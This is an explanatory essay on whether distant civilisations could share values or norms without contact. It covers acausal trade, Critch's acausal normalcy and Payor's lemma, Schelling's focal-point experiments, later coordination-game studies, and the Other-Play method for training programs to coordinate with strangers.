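# Which simple values might many civilisations share, and why do some become focal points?

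## What does it mean for civilisations that never meet to share a value?

In the ordinary sense, two civilisations share a value when both care about the same thing. The idea gets harder when they are too far apart for any signal to pass between them, because neither can teach, bargain with or punish the other, and any agreement has to come from each side's reasoning about what the other is probably like. There is a small literature in decision theory and AI safety on whether such agreement is possible and what it would be about. Here, "civilisation" means any population of intelligent beings, biological or artificial, that can act on shared norms. A norm is a statement that some kind of conduct is good or bad, whether or not anyone follows it.

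Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, proposed an answer in *Acausal normalcy* (2023). He wrote that paperclips are intuitively a silly thing to value, and that some concepts about as simple are "much more universally attended to as values". He meant this to correct an older story about how distant civilisations might deal with each other.

### Trade without contact

That older story is about acausal trade, in which parties who cannot affect each other serve each other's values because each can predict that the other does the same. In Critch's example, civilisation A cares about animal welfare and civilisation B cares about beautiful paperclips. A makes some paperclips, B gives some animals happy lives, and each gets more of what it values in the universe as a whole, though neither sees what the other has done. None of this matters to beings who are indifferent to what happens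 beyond their reach. A reader of *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an introduction to a related idea, raised this objection, and the point was conceded in the reply.

It is not obvious why either side would cooperate. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose separately and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. A could keep its metal and hope that B looks after the animals anyway. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which considers only the effects a choice causes, will do this. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that others would be foolish to cooperate with such an agent, since it would not cooperate in return.

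Acausal trade relies on prediction to solve this problem. If B can predict A well, B will foresee any plan by A to back out at the last moment, and will do nothing for the animals. Prediction has to enforce the deal, as reputation, retaliation and courts do in ordinary commerce. A can estimate how likely a civilisation like B is to exist and scale its effort to match, so it does not need to know that B exists.

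Evidential cooperation leads to a similar exchange when the parties reason alike. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, introduces it with two artificial agents that run identical source code and face a prisoner's dilemma. They cannot interact, but each one's choice is strong evidence of the other's, so each has a reason to cooperate. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies this reasoning to civilisations. If the universe is large enough, some of its inhabitants reason about these problems much as humans do, and taking their values into account gives us evidence that they take ours into account, without anyone having to check. The help also need not come from whoever we helped. In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld points out that X may help Y, who can do nothing for X, because others who can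 help X, and whom X cannot help, are likely to reason the same way.

In Treutlein's model, each civilisation has a type, meaning its values and circumstances, and beliefs about how common the other types are. A type benefits from compromise when its expected gain from other types' concessions, weighted by how common it believes they are, exceeds its loss from its own type's concessions, weighted by how common it believes its own type is. A civilisation that is certain everyone shares its type has nobody to trade with. The gains also shrink as belief in the other party falls. In Treutlein's toy example where utility grows with the square root of resources, they shrink roughly with the square of that belief; where utility grows with the logarithm, they shrink more slowly.

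The two ideas apply to different groups of agents. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* noted that evidential cooperation works only among agents whose decisions are already correlated, which may be a small group, and that simulation was meant to extend cooperation to strangers by letting them see what each would do. Critch wants to include those strangers without most of the simulation.

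### Critch's three corrections

In the usual story, A simulates B, who is simulating A, and so on, so the computation has no natural end. Critch's first correction is that each side can instead write out an argument, or a formal proof, about the other. A result called Payor's lemma shows that the proof need not fall into the same regress ("I will cooperate if you will cooperate if I will..."). Critch explains the lemma in plain words in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*.

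Let x stand for "everyone in the group cooperates", and let □x stand for "the group verifies, by logic, that x". Call the group trustworthy if □x → x, that is, if verifying that it will cooperate means that it really will. The lemma assumes that the group provably cooperates whenever it has verified its own trustworthiness, or in symbols □(□x → x) → x. The rest follows:

1. If the group cooperates, then it is trustworthy. This is trivial, since x implies "□x → x".
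2. So if the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy.
3. By assumption, verified trustworthiness leads it to cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □x → x, so the group is trustworthy.
5. Logic alone got us to step 4, so the group can verify that too.
6. By the assumption again, the group cooperates.

The parties can cooperate by proving things about each other, without simulating each other. In an earlier post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch estimates that this route is roughly three times as efficient as older ones, measured by the length and complexity of the proofs. The parties do not have to be copies of one another. Critch (2016) had already shown that agents with limited computing resources can reach mutual cooperation through such proofs, whereas previous schemes depended on a fragile test for whether two programs were identical.

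Readers objected that simulation might still be somewhat useful, since a simulator can cut the nesting short by filling in the inner results with something that takes less computation. That seems right, but Critch's case still holds as long as agents rely mostly on argument. A larger limitation is that the lemma doesn't depend on what "cooperates" means, so all six steps still hold if it means "makes paperclips". The lemma shows how an agreement can support itself once a group is disposed to act on verified trustworthiness, but it gives no reason to expect that disposition in strangers or to predict which agreement they would reach.

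Critch's second correction is that trading with one imagined partner at a time is inefficient. He argues that a civilisation does better to work out what the "acausal economy" as a whole would value and produce that, so that many others reward it at once. One reader of *Acausal normalcy* suggested an analogy for how a civilisation might work this out from one planet. We use notions like "government" and "economy" to predict roughly what people will do without modelling each person, and dealings among civilisations may have similarly coarse patterns. I think most readers would grant that the analogy makes such patterns plausible, but nobody has observed them. Another reader was not at all moved by the essay's arguments, and wondered whether a civilisation that devoted most of its resources to acausal dealings would count as "normal" in any sense we would recognise.

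The third correction is that civilisations also have some say over what the others value or tolerate. Critch describes an acausal society as well as an acausal economy. Members of this society can support norms against externalities, the harms that a bargain does to third parties, and can refuse certain kinds of trade altogether, as states do with an embargo. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, asked why this should produce norms, when each civilisation might instead work out its ultimate values, encode them in a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and merge that with everyone else's. Critch answered that merging leaves a civilisation open to exploitation. The parties have to settle whether to add the functions or multiply them, and what to do about a member that has exaggerated its preferences to skew the result in its favour. They therefore need norms about whether and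 how to merge before they can do so. This answer shows that some norms come before a merger, but not how many would remain after it.

### The loop between common and approved

Critch connects the corrections through a loop in which what is normal (common) creates a focal point for what is normative (agreed to be desirable), and vice versa. A focal point, or Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people who cannot communicate pick because each expects the others to pick it.

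This loop operates at a bus stop where most people queue. A newcomer who wonders what the others would hold against him can easily guess that it's pushing in. He queues, and before long he frowns at people who push in, so the next newcomer sees more queuing and more frowning. Critch thinks moral philosophy has long been a very approximate version of this process, in which people reflect on whether others who reflect on a norm would support it, and support it themselves if they conclude that those others would.

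Loops of this kind strengthen whatever they start from. A town where everyone crowds the door could settle into that habit just as firmly. Whether civilisations with no common history come to share a value therefore depends almost entirely on whether they have a common starting point. Critch suggests respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes or fences, as that starting point.

### Five things "attended to" could mean

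The phrase "universally attended to as values" can express at least five different claims, which are easy to confuse because they are often true together in daily life.

- People notice the concept. Every driver knows what a pothole is, and none of them wants more.
- People value the thing as an end. Parents want their child to be happy and would be puzzled if someone asked what the happiness was for.
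- People value it as a means. A commuter wants a train ticket for the sake of the journey, and throws it away afterwards.
- People recognise it as the expected answer. Critch recalls communities, where he grew up, in which anyone told to match everybody else's reply on a survey would have said that premarital sex is bad.
- People obey it. Drivers stop at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning, including those who think the light is pointless.

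Most people in the communities Critch describes were having premarital sex, even though everyone knew it was disapproved of. The feedback between what is common and what is approved can therefore stall for a long time, leaving the two in conflict.

Which of the five he needs depends on the part of the argument. Trade requires civilisations to value the thing as an end. A civilisation that wants iron only for building gains nothing from iron in a galaxy it will never reach, however many other civilisations want iron too. Critch leaves the matter open in 2023, remarking that for any popular norm, some beings probably uphold it because it is useful and others for its own sake, and that evolution and discussion can turn either attitude into the other. The difference still affects what one should do. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the example of ancestors who prized monogamy.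 If they prized it because it limited disease, tests and condoms have weakened the reason, and someone who wants to honour their values can let the rule go, but the rule still counts if they prized it for its own sake.

Sharing a norm requires less than sharing a value. Critch's fuller treatment of the subject, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), bases its conclusions on recognition. He distinguishes the beings who say that a norm is the expected answer from those who know it with confidence, those who endorse the norm and those who adhere to it. In one of his examples, about 1% of a population adheres somewhat to "X is good", about 99% has no norm on the matter and practically nobody holds that X is bad. "Good" could still be the answer that everyone expects, if it is easy to work out that "X is good" is the more useful norm. This conclusion is weaker than the plainest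 reading of the 2023 sentence, which is that many civilisations actually value the thing. Showing that they value it would take further evidence about what other minds are like.

### Common, focal and right

Whether a value is common, whether it is focal and whether it is right are separate questions. An observer with access to every civilisation could use a survey to find out which values are common. Which values are focal depends on what the same beings would say if each knew that all of them were trying to give the same answer. Which values are right is a question about how anyone ought to live, and it can't be settled by surveying what beings value or what they would say. In Critch's communities, premarital sex was common, but the focal verdict was that it is bad. A person there who wanted to know whether it was actually wrong would have learned little from either fact.

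Critch himself insists on the last distinction. He says that calling something "Schelling-good", his term for the focal verdict, is "not at all the same" as calling it good, and that the gap between what is and what ought to be remains. Habryka, a commenter on the 2026 essay, pressed him on what the concept was for. Habryka would rather act on his own all-things-considered morality than on a cosmic consensus, and he suspected the consensus would be that he should. Critch thought that sounded reasonable, and wanted the focal answer to have nonzero weight among other considerations.

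Critch's claims about AI are just as limited. He wrote in *Acausal normalcy* that such norms "are not laws of physics". Humans already break them often, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. He does not offer them as a solution to existential safety, the problem of keeping humanity from destroying itself, and he does not think they make that problem less important. One commenter argued that even if we could work out these norms, they would not matter in the years when advanced AI arrives, because humanity is too unprepared for them to affect what happens. Critch agreed, and added that humans seem quite likely to destroy themselves with AI fairly soon.

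## How do people coordinate when they cannot talk?

In what game theorists call a pure coordination game, the players want only to make matching choices and do not care which match they make. In the simplest version, two people each name one of K options without talking. Both win a prize if they name the same option, and neither does otherwise. A couple who lose each other in a department store face much the same problem, since they can meet on any floor as long as both go there.

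The usual tool for predicting what players will do is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. It helps little in matching games, because every match is an equilibrium. If both players are about to say "heads", neither gains by changing to "tails", and the same is true if both are about to say "tails". Standard theory considers only the players, their options and their payoffs. Swapping the names of two options doesn't change the payoffs, so a theory that ignores names gives no reason to choose one over the other. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players try to name the same number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

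Even when one match is plainly better, it is surprisingly hard to say why players should choose it. *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) discusses the Hi–Lo game, in which both players get $10 if both choose Hi, $1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ. Everyone chooses Hi, but Hi is the better choice only for someone who expects the other player to choose it. Simulating the other player leads to the same endless regress as it did for civilisations A and B. Even a player who cares about the other's winnings as much as her own still needs to know what the other will choose.

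### Schelling's questions

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960), Schelling looked at how people coordinate without talking by giving a set of puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. In each puzzle, a player succeeds by giving the same answer as a partner or as everyone else. He printed the tallies in a footnote.

| Task | Leading answer | Tally |
|---|---|---|
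| Name "heads" or "tails" | Heads | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Circle one of six numbers in a row | 7, slightly ahead of 100 | The first three numbers took 37 of 41 votes |
| Tick one of sixteen squares in a grid | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Choose a place to meet someone in New York City | The information booth at Grand Central Station | An absolute majority |
| Choose the time of that meeting | 12 noon | Virtually everyone |
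| Write a positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name an amount of money, which you get if all agree | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Split $100 into two piles as your partner does | 50–50 | 36 of 41 |
| Vote for the winner, after a first ballot of Robinson 29, Jones 28, Smith 19, Brown 15, White 9 | Robinson | 20 of 22 |

People who missed the most common answer were often close to it. All but three of those who didn't choose the corner square ticked another square on the same diagonal. Only three people named an amount of money that was not a power of ten. One of them wrote $64 and another $64,000, after a quiz show of the time and its successor. Schelling also tried a version of the election in which Jones and Robinson tied at 28 votes each, hoping to show that a tie prevents coordination, but 16 of 18 people voted for Jones, apparently because his name came earlier in the list.

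In Schelling's account, these answers are all conspicuous and unique, and he thought uniqueness might matter more. Most people trying to meet a partner went to the crossroads when the map had one crossroads and many houses, and to the house when it had one house and many crossroads. On one map of the second kind, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one. A house may be the most striking thing on a map, but if there are three equally striking houses, two players who both choose a house have only a one in three chance of meeting.

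People coordinate only partly by logic. Schelling attributed the number 1's lead to logic, but he also remarked that poets may do better than logicians at the game. The players have to find a clue before they can reason about it, and any clue will work if both recognise it as the one to use. The couple in the store need a place so obvious that each is sure the other is sure of it. The limiting case is common knowledge, in which everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

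### The chance of a match

The tallies can be turned into a probability. Suppose that a share p₁ of a population chooses option 1, a share p₂ chooses option 2, and so on. Two people drawn at random both choose option 1 with probability p₁ × p₁. Adding up the same product for every option gives the chance that they match:

P(match) = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²

In Schelling's heads-or-tails question, 36 of 42 people (85.7%) chose heads. At that rate, two people would both choose heads about 73.5% of the time and both choose tails about 2% of the time, so they would match about 75.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins.

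If the K options are equally popular, the chance of a match, P(match), is K × (1/K)², or 1/K. This is the lowest possible chance, because the squared differences between the shares and 1/K add up to P(match) − 1/K, and a sum of squares cannot be negative. On a grid of sixteen squares, random players have a 6.25% chance of matching. In Schelling's sample, 24 of 41 people chose the corner square, which gives a chance of at least 34%. The result for the open-ended question about a positive number is more impressive, because there are infinitely many numbers to choose from. Two-fifths of the sample chose 1, which alone gives any pair a 16% chance.

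Squaring also makes divided opinion expensive. With one obvious landmark that everyone uses, everyone meets; with two equally obvious ones, half the pairs fail.

Experimenters usually apply a small correction because they have a group of n people and nobody can be paired with herself. If mᵢ people choose option i, the coordination index is the sum of mᵢ(mᵢ − 1) over all the options, divided by n(n − 1). For Schelling's coin question, it is 0.749. Multiplying the index by K, the number of options, makes questions with different numbers of options comparable. A score of 1 then means no better than chance, and Schelling's respondents scored about 1.5.

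### Picking and trying to match

People can score highly without coordinating. If most people like saying "heads", two of them will often match without thinking about each other. To separate shared taste from coordination, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared people who merely picked an answer with people who tried to give the same answer as a partner. Those trying to match agreed far more often, and their most common answer sometimes differed from the pickers', so shared taste alone could not explain their agreement.

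Mehta and colleagues distinguished three ways in which an option can stand out. Suppose people are asked to name a day of the year. A day has primary salience for a person if it comes to her mind first, before she thinks about anybody else, as her own birthday might. It has secondary salience if she expects it to have primary salience for others, so that she names the day she thinks would come to most people's minds first. It has Schelling salience if it follows from a rule that would lead everyone to the same answer if everyone used it, such as "choose the first day of the calendar". The rule "choose your birthday" doesn't qualify, because people following it would usually give different answers.

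Each of a thousand people may be deeply attached to her own birthday, but that attachment does not help two of them choose the same date. The same applies to values. Strong feeling about a value does not make it a good focal point, so a player looking for one has to set aside how strongly she feels.

### Two explanations, and a third

Secondary salience and Schelling salience correspond to rival theories of what goes on in a player's head.

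Level-k reasoning starts from an imagined level-0 player, who does not think strategically and picks whatever appeals to her. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. In a pure coordination game, the best reply to level-0 players is the option they choose most often, and the best reply at every higher level is to choose it too. A small lead can therefore become near-unanimity. Suppose that 12% of people asked to name any flower would say "rose" and 11% would say "tulip". Players who know this and want to match will all say "rose". The theory explains why people agree much more when they are trying to match than when they are merely picking, but it requires them to judge correctly which option has the lead.

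In team reasoning, the player instead asks which rule would be best for us if we both followed it, and then does her own part. In the Hi–Lo game the answer is obvious. The theory changes the question she asks but not what she wants, so it doesn't have to assume that she is generous.

Level-k theory and team reasoning usually predict the same choice, so an experimenter has to look for cases where their predictions differ. Suppose four holiday destinations are on offer, three equally attractive beaches and a dreary inland town. Hardly anyone would pick the town or guess that a stranger had picked it. But two people who badly want to end up in the same place do best to go there, because it is the only one of its kind. A team reasoner can work this out, but a level-k player would never choose the town because she begins from what people like.

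Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) built their experiments on this idea. They gave people in Amsterdam and in Nottingham fourteen multiple-choice questions, with around 50 participants, under three instructions. Some just picked an option, some guessed what a randomly paired participant would choose, and some tried to coordinate with a partner. If level-k reasoning is right, people trying to coordinate should give much the same answers as people who guess, but if team reasoning is right, they may instead choose an option that few would pick or guess.

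The Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, but the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory, a close relative of level-k in which each player responds to a mixture of the levels below her. In a later study that put the same questions to language models, Aharon and colleagues also sorted the human answers by the property that made them stand out. In Amsterdam, people who picked or guessed relied more on how extreme an option was, while those who coordinated switched to another criterion and did better. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that how people reason depends on the context of the decision. This seems a fair reading, but it leaves us without a single theory that predicts which answer will be focal.

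Team reasoning also has a gap, because the players have to agree on a rule and there is usually more than one. When the task is to write a positive number, "choose the smallest" leads to 1, but the three-fifths of Schelling's sample who wrote something else may have had good rules too. Choosing a rule is then another coordination game. If the players solve it, they do so because one rule is more obvious than the rest. The theory therefore still depends on salience, but of rules instead of options. This may well be progress, since there are often fewer plausible rules than options.

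People also miss good rules that are open to them. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, gave players sets of options in which one belonged to a different category from the rest. When the set was Franklin Pierce, James Buchanan and Tianjin, two little-known American presidents and a Chinese city, most players chose the city. Across several games, players readily converged on the odd one out when no option was prominent, but stopped doing so when some were. Two famous names, for example, could both attract attention, so that players divide between them and overlook the option that would have brought them together. These results suggest that prominence can hinder agreement when more than one option has it. Schelling had supposed that people would notice the ambiguity and turn to a plainer feature that was unique, but it seems they often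 don't.

Misyak and colleagues propose a third account, virtual bargaining. People imagine the deal they would strike if they could talk, and act on it if the deal is obvious to both. Two people about to carry a table across a room each walk to the end that makes sense for the pair, even if both started nearer the same end. Schelling had earlier made a similar suggestion, that the separated couple might ask where they would have agreed to meet if they had discussed it. The imagined deal can also reflect differences in power. If a lazy despot and a servant have to move the table, both know without speaking that the servant will take the longer walk. But the formal version uses only the payoffs, not the names of the options, so it cannot explain why people say "heads" over "tails".

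### When the prizes differ

Schelling then changed the prizes so that the players preferred different outcomes. In his revised coin game, A gets $3 and B gets $2 if both choose heads, A gets $2 and B gets $3 if both choose tails, and neither gets anything if they differ. If every player held out for $3, nobody would win anything. Of the A players, 16 of 22 chose heads. So did 15 of 22 B players, even though matching on tails would have paid them more. Given how the A players chose, heads was the better choice for a B player, worth about $1.45 on average compared with $0.82 for tails.

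Other versions gave similar results. Three players each had to write the letters A, B and C in some order. If all three orders agreed, the player whose letter came first received $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Nine of 12 A players, 10 of 12 B players and 14 of 16 C players wrote ABC, even though that order gave C players the smallest prize. In another game, two players acting as commanders each drew a line to divide a map, aiming to leave no overlap or gap between their areas. Fourteen players on each side drew their line along the river, while the fifteen who ignored the river drew fourteen different lines. Schelling's explanation was that players who dislike the obvious answer can't propose another because they can't talk to each other.

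The signal also does not have to be fair. In one puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a tax of $25 without conferring, and most people divided it in proportion to income, as $10 and $15. When Schelling added facts about family size and spending habits, most people on both sides split the same $25 equally. The extra information had made proportionality less conspicuous, so they used the cruder rule.

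Schelling thought these games showed much the same thing as the purely cooperative ones, but his tallies support that reading less well when put through the matching formula. In the revised coin game, an A player and a B player match with probability (16/22 × 15/22) + (6/22 × 7/22), or about 58%. With equal prizes the figure was 75.5%. Coin-tossing would have given 50%, so a difference of a dollar seems to have removed about two-thirds of the advantage that the word "heads" provided. The samples are far too small for a precise estimate, but the direction agrees with later work.

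In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested how people coordinate without talking. In one game, players imagined that they and a University of Chicago student were each choosing between the Sears Tower and the much less famous AT&T Building across the street. In one version, both would receive $100 for meeting at either building. In the other, one would receive $100 and the other $110, with the larger sum going to a different player at each building. The published instructions also describe a classroom game for real money, in which two players chose X or Y for $5 each, or for $5 and $6. In another game, players ticked one of three slices of a pie.

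Conspicuous names often led players to coordinate when the prizes were equal, as in earlier work. But when the prizes differed even slightly, the names lost much of their effect and players often failed to match. The pattern of failures varied in complicated ways with the size of the difference, which Crawford and colleagues took as a sign of level-k reasoning.

Level-k reasoning goes wrong in the $5-and-$6 game when each player assumes the other chooses at random. Player 1 gets $6 if both choose Y, and player 2 gets $6 if both choose X.

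1. At level 1, each goes for the match that pays her more. Player 1 chooses Y, player 2 chooses X, and they miss.
2. At level 2, each expects the other to be at level 1 and gives way. Player 1 chooses X, player 2 chooses Y, and they miss again.
3. They match if one is at level 1 and the other at level 2, so that one insists while the other yields.

Two people who think equally hard about each other will therefore fail to coordinate. The name "X" could help them, but only if they expect it to attract an unthinking player. Let p be the chance that such a player chooses X. Player 1 then expects $5 × p from choosing X and $6 × (1 − p) from choosing Y, so X is better for her once p is above 6/11, or about 55%. For the two skyscrapers the threshold is about 52%, and an unthinking player ought to choose a famous tower more often than that. Since the names lost so much of their effect in practice,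 unequal prizes probably lead players to imagine someone drawn to the money instead of the name.

In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, van Elten and Penczynski (2019) had group members communicate and gave them an incentive to explain their choices. Team reasoning played an important part when payoffs were equal, but when they were unequal, players reasoned in levels and frequently failed to coordinate. This suggests that a conflict of interest makes people less likely to ask what would be good for both, as well as pulling them towards different options.

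Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games in which two players were paid only if they chose the same one of three options. Two of the options were mirror images that players had no way to tell apart, so the third was always the best choice for the pair. People were more likely to choose it when it also gave them more equal shares, and less likely when both would have earned more by matching on either of the other two. Suppose the mirror-image options pay each player $10 and the third pays each $9. Two players who insist on $10 will fail to match half the time and average $5, but giving up a dollar still seems hard. Equality may be part of the reason why 36 of 40 people claimed exactly $50 when Schelling asked them to divide $100 without communicating, with nothing for anyone if the claims came to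 more than $100.

Whether civilisations that never meet could coordinate depends a good deal on which of these games they are playing. If they are deciding what to make for one another, their payoffs are unequal, because each would rather the others settled on something it already values. The laboratory results are discouraging for this case. Payoffs are equal when beings only have to say which answer others will give, as with Critch's focal verdicts. Economists elicit social norms in the same way, by paying people to match others' judgements of an act. The experiments therefore support the idea that strangers could converge on a verdict more than the idea that they would all act on it.

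### Who is looking for whom

All of these results come from people who knew roughly who their partners were, which matters because prominence depends on time, place and who the people are. The people Schelling asked about meeting in New York probably lived around New Haven, Connecticut, and he thought this might explain the votes for Grand Central Station. He also noted that ordinary people lost on a circular plain may well walk to its centre, but that only someone who knows mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one.

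Visitors who lose each other in Paris will tend to choose the Eiffel Tower, but one Parisian reader of Critch chose the square in front of Notre-Dame. Either choice can be right, depending on who is being met. A Parisian looking for another Parisian may do well at the cathedral, but if she knows she is looking for a tourist, she should go to the tower, even if she dislikes it.

The matching formula needs one change to cover players from different populations. If the first population's shares are p₁, p₂, …, p_K and the second's are q₁, q₂, …, q_K, a player from each will match with probability p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_Kq_K. If 80% of visitors choose the tower and 20% the square, and Parisians do the reverse, two visitors meet 68% of the time, and so do two Parisians. A visitor and a Parisian meet only 32% of the time, less than the 50% they would achieve by each tossing a coin. In the extreme case,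 players always match within their own population and never match across populations.

A player who doesn't know which population her partner comes from should choose the tower if she thinks a visitor is more likely, and the square if she thinks a Parisian is more likely. She and her partner still both know the two places and can tell them apart, but strangers with no common names for anything could not assume this.

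## What can stand out to strangers who share no culture?

In 2006, an American television programme sent teams of strangers to find each other in New York City with no agreed meeting place. They met within hours, on the observation deck of the Empire State Building and in Times Square. Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, a paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, recalls the episode because the teams shared a culture. They knew the skyscraper from famous films and the square from the New Year's Eve broadcast. A visitor who had seen neither the films nor the broadcast would have had little reason to choose those places, and one from another planet would have had none.

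In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch asks what beings would answer if they shared no history and no knowledge beyond what comes with belonging to a successful civilisation. He expects such a broad population to agree most readily on very simple, general ideas. That expectation is sound only if something can stand out without a common culture and "simple" means much the same thing to everyone.

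### Options without names

Economists model such strangers as players who have no common names for things. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies players who want the same outcome, repeatedly face the same matching problem, and are unsure how their partners will respond. A player gains nothing by planning to "choose A", because her partner may know the same object as B. She can only use plans that treat two options alike whenever she and her partner have no common way to tell them apart.

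Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, imagine two players who each hire a game theorist as an adviser. The advisers never speak to each other. One labels the objects A, B, C and D, starting from the top left, while the other may start from the bottom right. If both then say "choose A", their clients will pick different objects. An adviser therefore has to give equal probability to objects that cannot be told apart, and the same advice to players who cannot be told apart. The advice must also be a Nash equilibrium. With four identical objects and four players around a table, the only advice that meets these conditions is to choose at random, and all the players agree one time in 64.

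Suppose two players try to choose the same disc from a set of five, which each sees in a different random order. If the discs are identical, the players match one time in five. If one disc is larger than the rest, both can choose it and match every time. They only need to notice that four of the objects are alike and one is different, even if neither player has seen a disc before.

Some differences don't help strangers match. With six discs of the same size, three red and three blue, the players can see two groups, but strangers have no more reason to choose red than blue, since each is the colour of three discs. They choose at random and match one time in six. Two players from a culture where red always comes first would each take a red disc and match one time in three. The discs are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the shared ranking of colours.

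| Discs | What strangers can do | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Five alike | Choose at random | 1 in 5 |
| Four alike, one different | Choose the odd one | Certain |
| Two red, two blue, one green | Choose the green one | Certain |
| Two red, three blue | Choose from the smaller group | 1 in 2 |
| Three red, three blue | Choose at random | 1 in 6 |
| Two red, one blue, one green | Choose a colour that occurs once, or the colour that occurs twice | 1 in 2, if both use the same rule |

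Two strangers' best chance of making the same choice is one in m, where m is the size of the smallest group of options that both can pick out. With two options and unfamiliar labels, they can't do better than a coin toss. This matters for Critch's question, which has two possible answers, "good" and "bad". Strangers could coordinate on one of them only if they recognised each word by its function.

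In the last row of the table, two rules are equally good, but a player who uses one will never match a player who uses the other. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics assume that players bring a "meta-norm" to the game, a general way of ranking options that doesn't depend on having seen that game before. They don't specify what it contains, and they knew of no study of which features stand out at this level. Goyal and Janssen, who examined Haller and Crawford's model among others, argued that results of this kind already assume some convention. The criticism seems right. Structure can help strangers a great deal, but when it leaves options tied, they can break the tie only with something they already share.

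An option can also stand out by its payoff, even if it pays less than the others, as in the games of Faillo and colleagues. In Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's example, matching on any of three interchangeable objects pays each player $12, but players who aim for them match only a third of the time, so they win $4 on average. The pair does better to choose a fourth object whenever matching on it pays each player more than $4. A value might therefore be focal among strangers without being anyone's favourite.

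Learning more about the options can make it harder for strangers to settle on the same one. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics describe five objects that carry two sets of unfamiliar marks. Under either set alone, the objects form two matching pairs and a single, and the single stands out. The same object is unpaired in both sets, but the other four are paired differently, so anyone who combines the sets finds five objects with five different descriptions, and none stands out. This conclusion depends on treating each combination of marks as one indivisible label. Someone who keeps the two sets separate will see that the unpaired object is the only one that shares no mark with any other. Two strangers who analyse the same objects differently could therefore disagree about whether any of them stands out.

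### Noticing what others will notice

Players can also fail to coordinate because some of them miss a useful feature. Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, tested this with a disc divided into five equal sectors, two black and three white. They rotated and flipped the disc at random for each player, so that nobody could rely on "top" or "left". In one version, one white sector lay between the two black ones and the other two lay side by side. Someone who sees only the colours does best to choose black, because two black sectors give a 1 in 2 chance of matching and three white ones give 1 in 3. Someone who also notices the arrangement can find the white sector between the two black ones, the only one in that position.

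Whether she should choose the enclosed sector depends on how many others have noticed it. Let q be the share of players who will choose it, and suppose the rest choose at random between the two black sectors. She matches with probability q if she chooses the enclosed sector and (1 − q)/2 if she chooses a black one. The enclosed sector is therefore better only if q is above 1/3, so an observant player should still choose black if she expects too few others to notice the enclosed sector.

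Blume and Gneezy had people play this game both with a partner and against themselves. Some failed to match even their own choices, which suggests that they had not found the unique sector. But people also played differently with a partner than against themselves, and Blume and Gneezy concluded that coordination failed as much because players couldn't count on others to see the sector as because they missed it themselves. When players could take another option instead of the game, those who chose to play seemed to signal that they had understood it, and their partners were more likely to choose the unique sector than players in the ordinary version.

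Civilisations may differ in ability far more than the participants in one experiment, and they can't signal. A focal point for all of them would have to be obvious to the least capable of those that count, and the others would have to know that it was. This is a good argument for Critch's preference for simple ideas. One theoretical result points the other way. *Coordination and Sophistication* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2022) models one-off games with no focal point and no communication, and finds that players in some standard games are more likely to coordinate if they think they differ in ability. But the players need some idea of how their partner differs, and civilisations that never meet would have to guess.

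Players who meet more than once can use their shared past to coordinate, but civilisations that never meet have no such past. In Haller and Crawford's examples, precedents become focal points. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics describe an earlier experiment by Blume and Gneezy in which a single earlier round can be enough. Two players each choose one of nine identical sectors on a disc, and the experimenters then mark both choices in the same way, without showing who made which. In the second round, the players win a prize if they choose the same sector. If they chose the same one the first time, it is now the only marked sector. If they chose different ones, the two marks divide the seven remaining sectors into two arcs. Because seven is odd, only one arc has an odd number of sectors, and so only that arc has a middle sector. Both players can choose it and be certain of a match. People often found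 the corresponding choice on a disc with three sectors but failed to do so with nine.

### Programs that play with strangers

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problem with programs that learn cooperative games by self-play, in which a program practises with copies of itself. The copies develop private conventions and then do badly with a program from a separate training run. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they pull the same one of the first nine, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Self-play settles on one of the first nine because matching there scores higher. Two programs from separate runs then pull the same lever one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11.

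Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called Other-Play, which shuffles the partner's names for interchangeable options. During training, a program earns only 0.11 for pulling one of the nine interchangeable levers but 0.9 for pulling the tenth, so it learns to pull the tenth. Other-Play also raised scores in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, when separately trained programs played together and, in preliminary tests, when programs played with humans.

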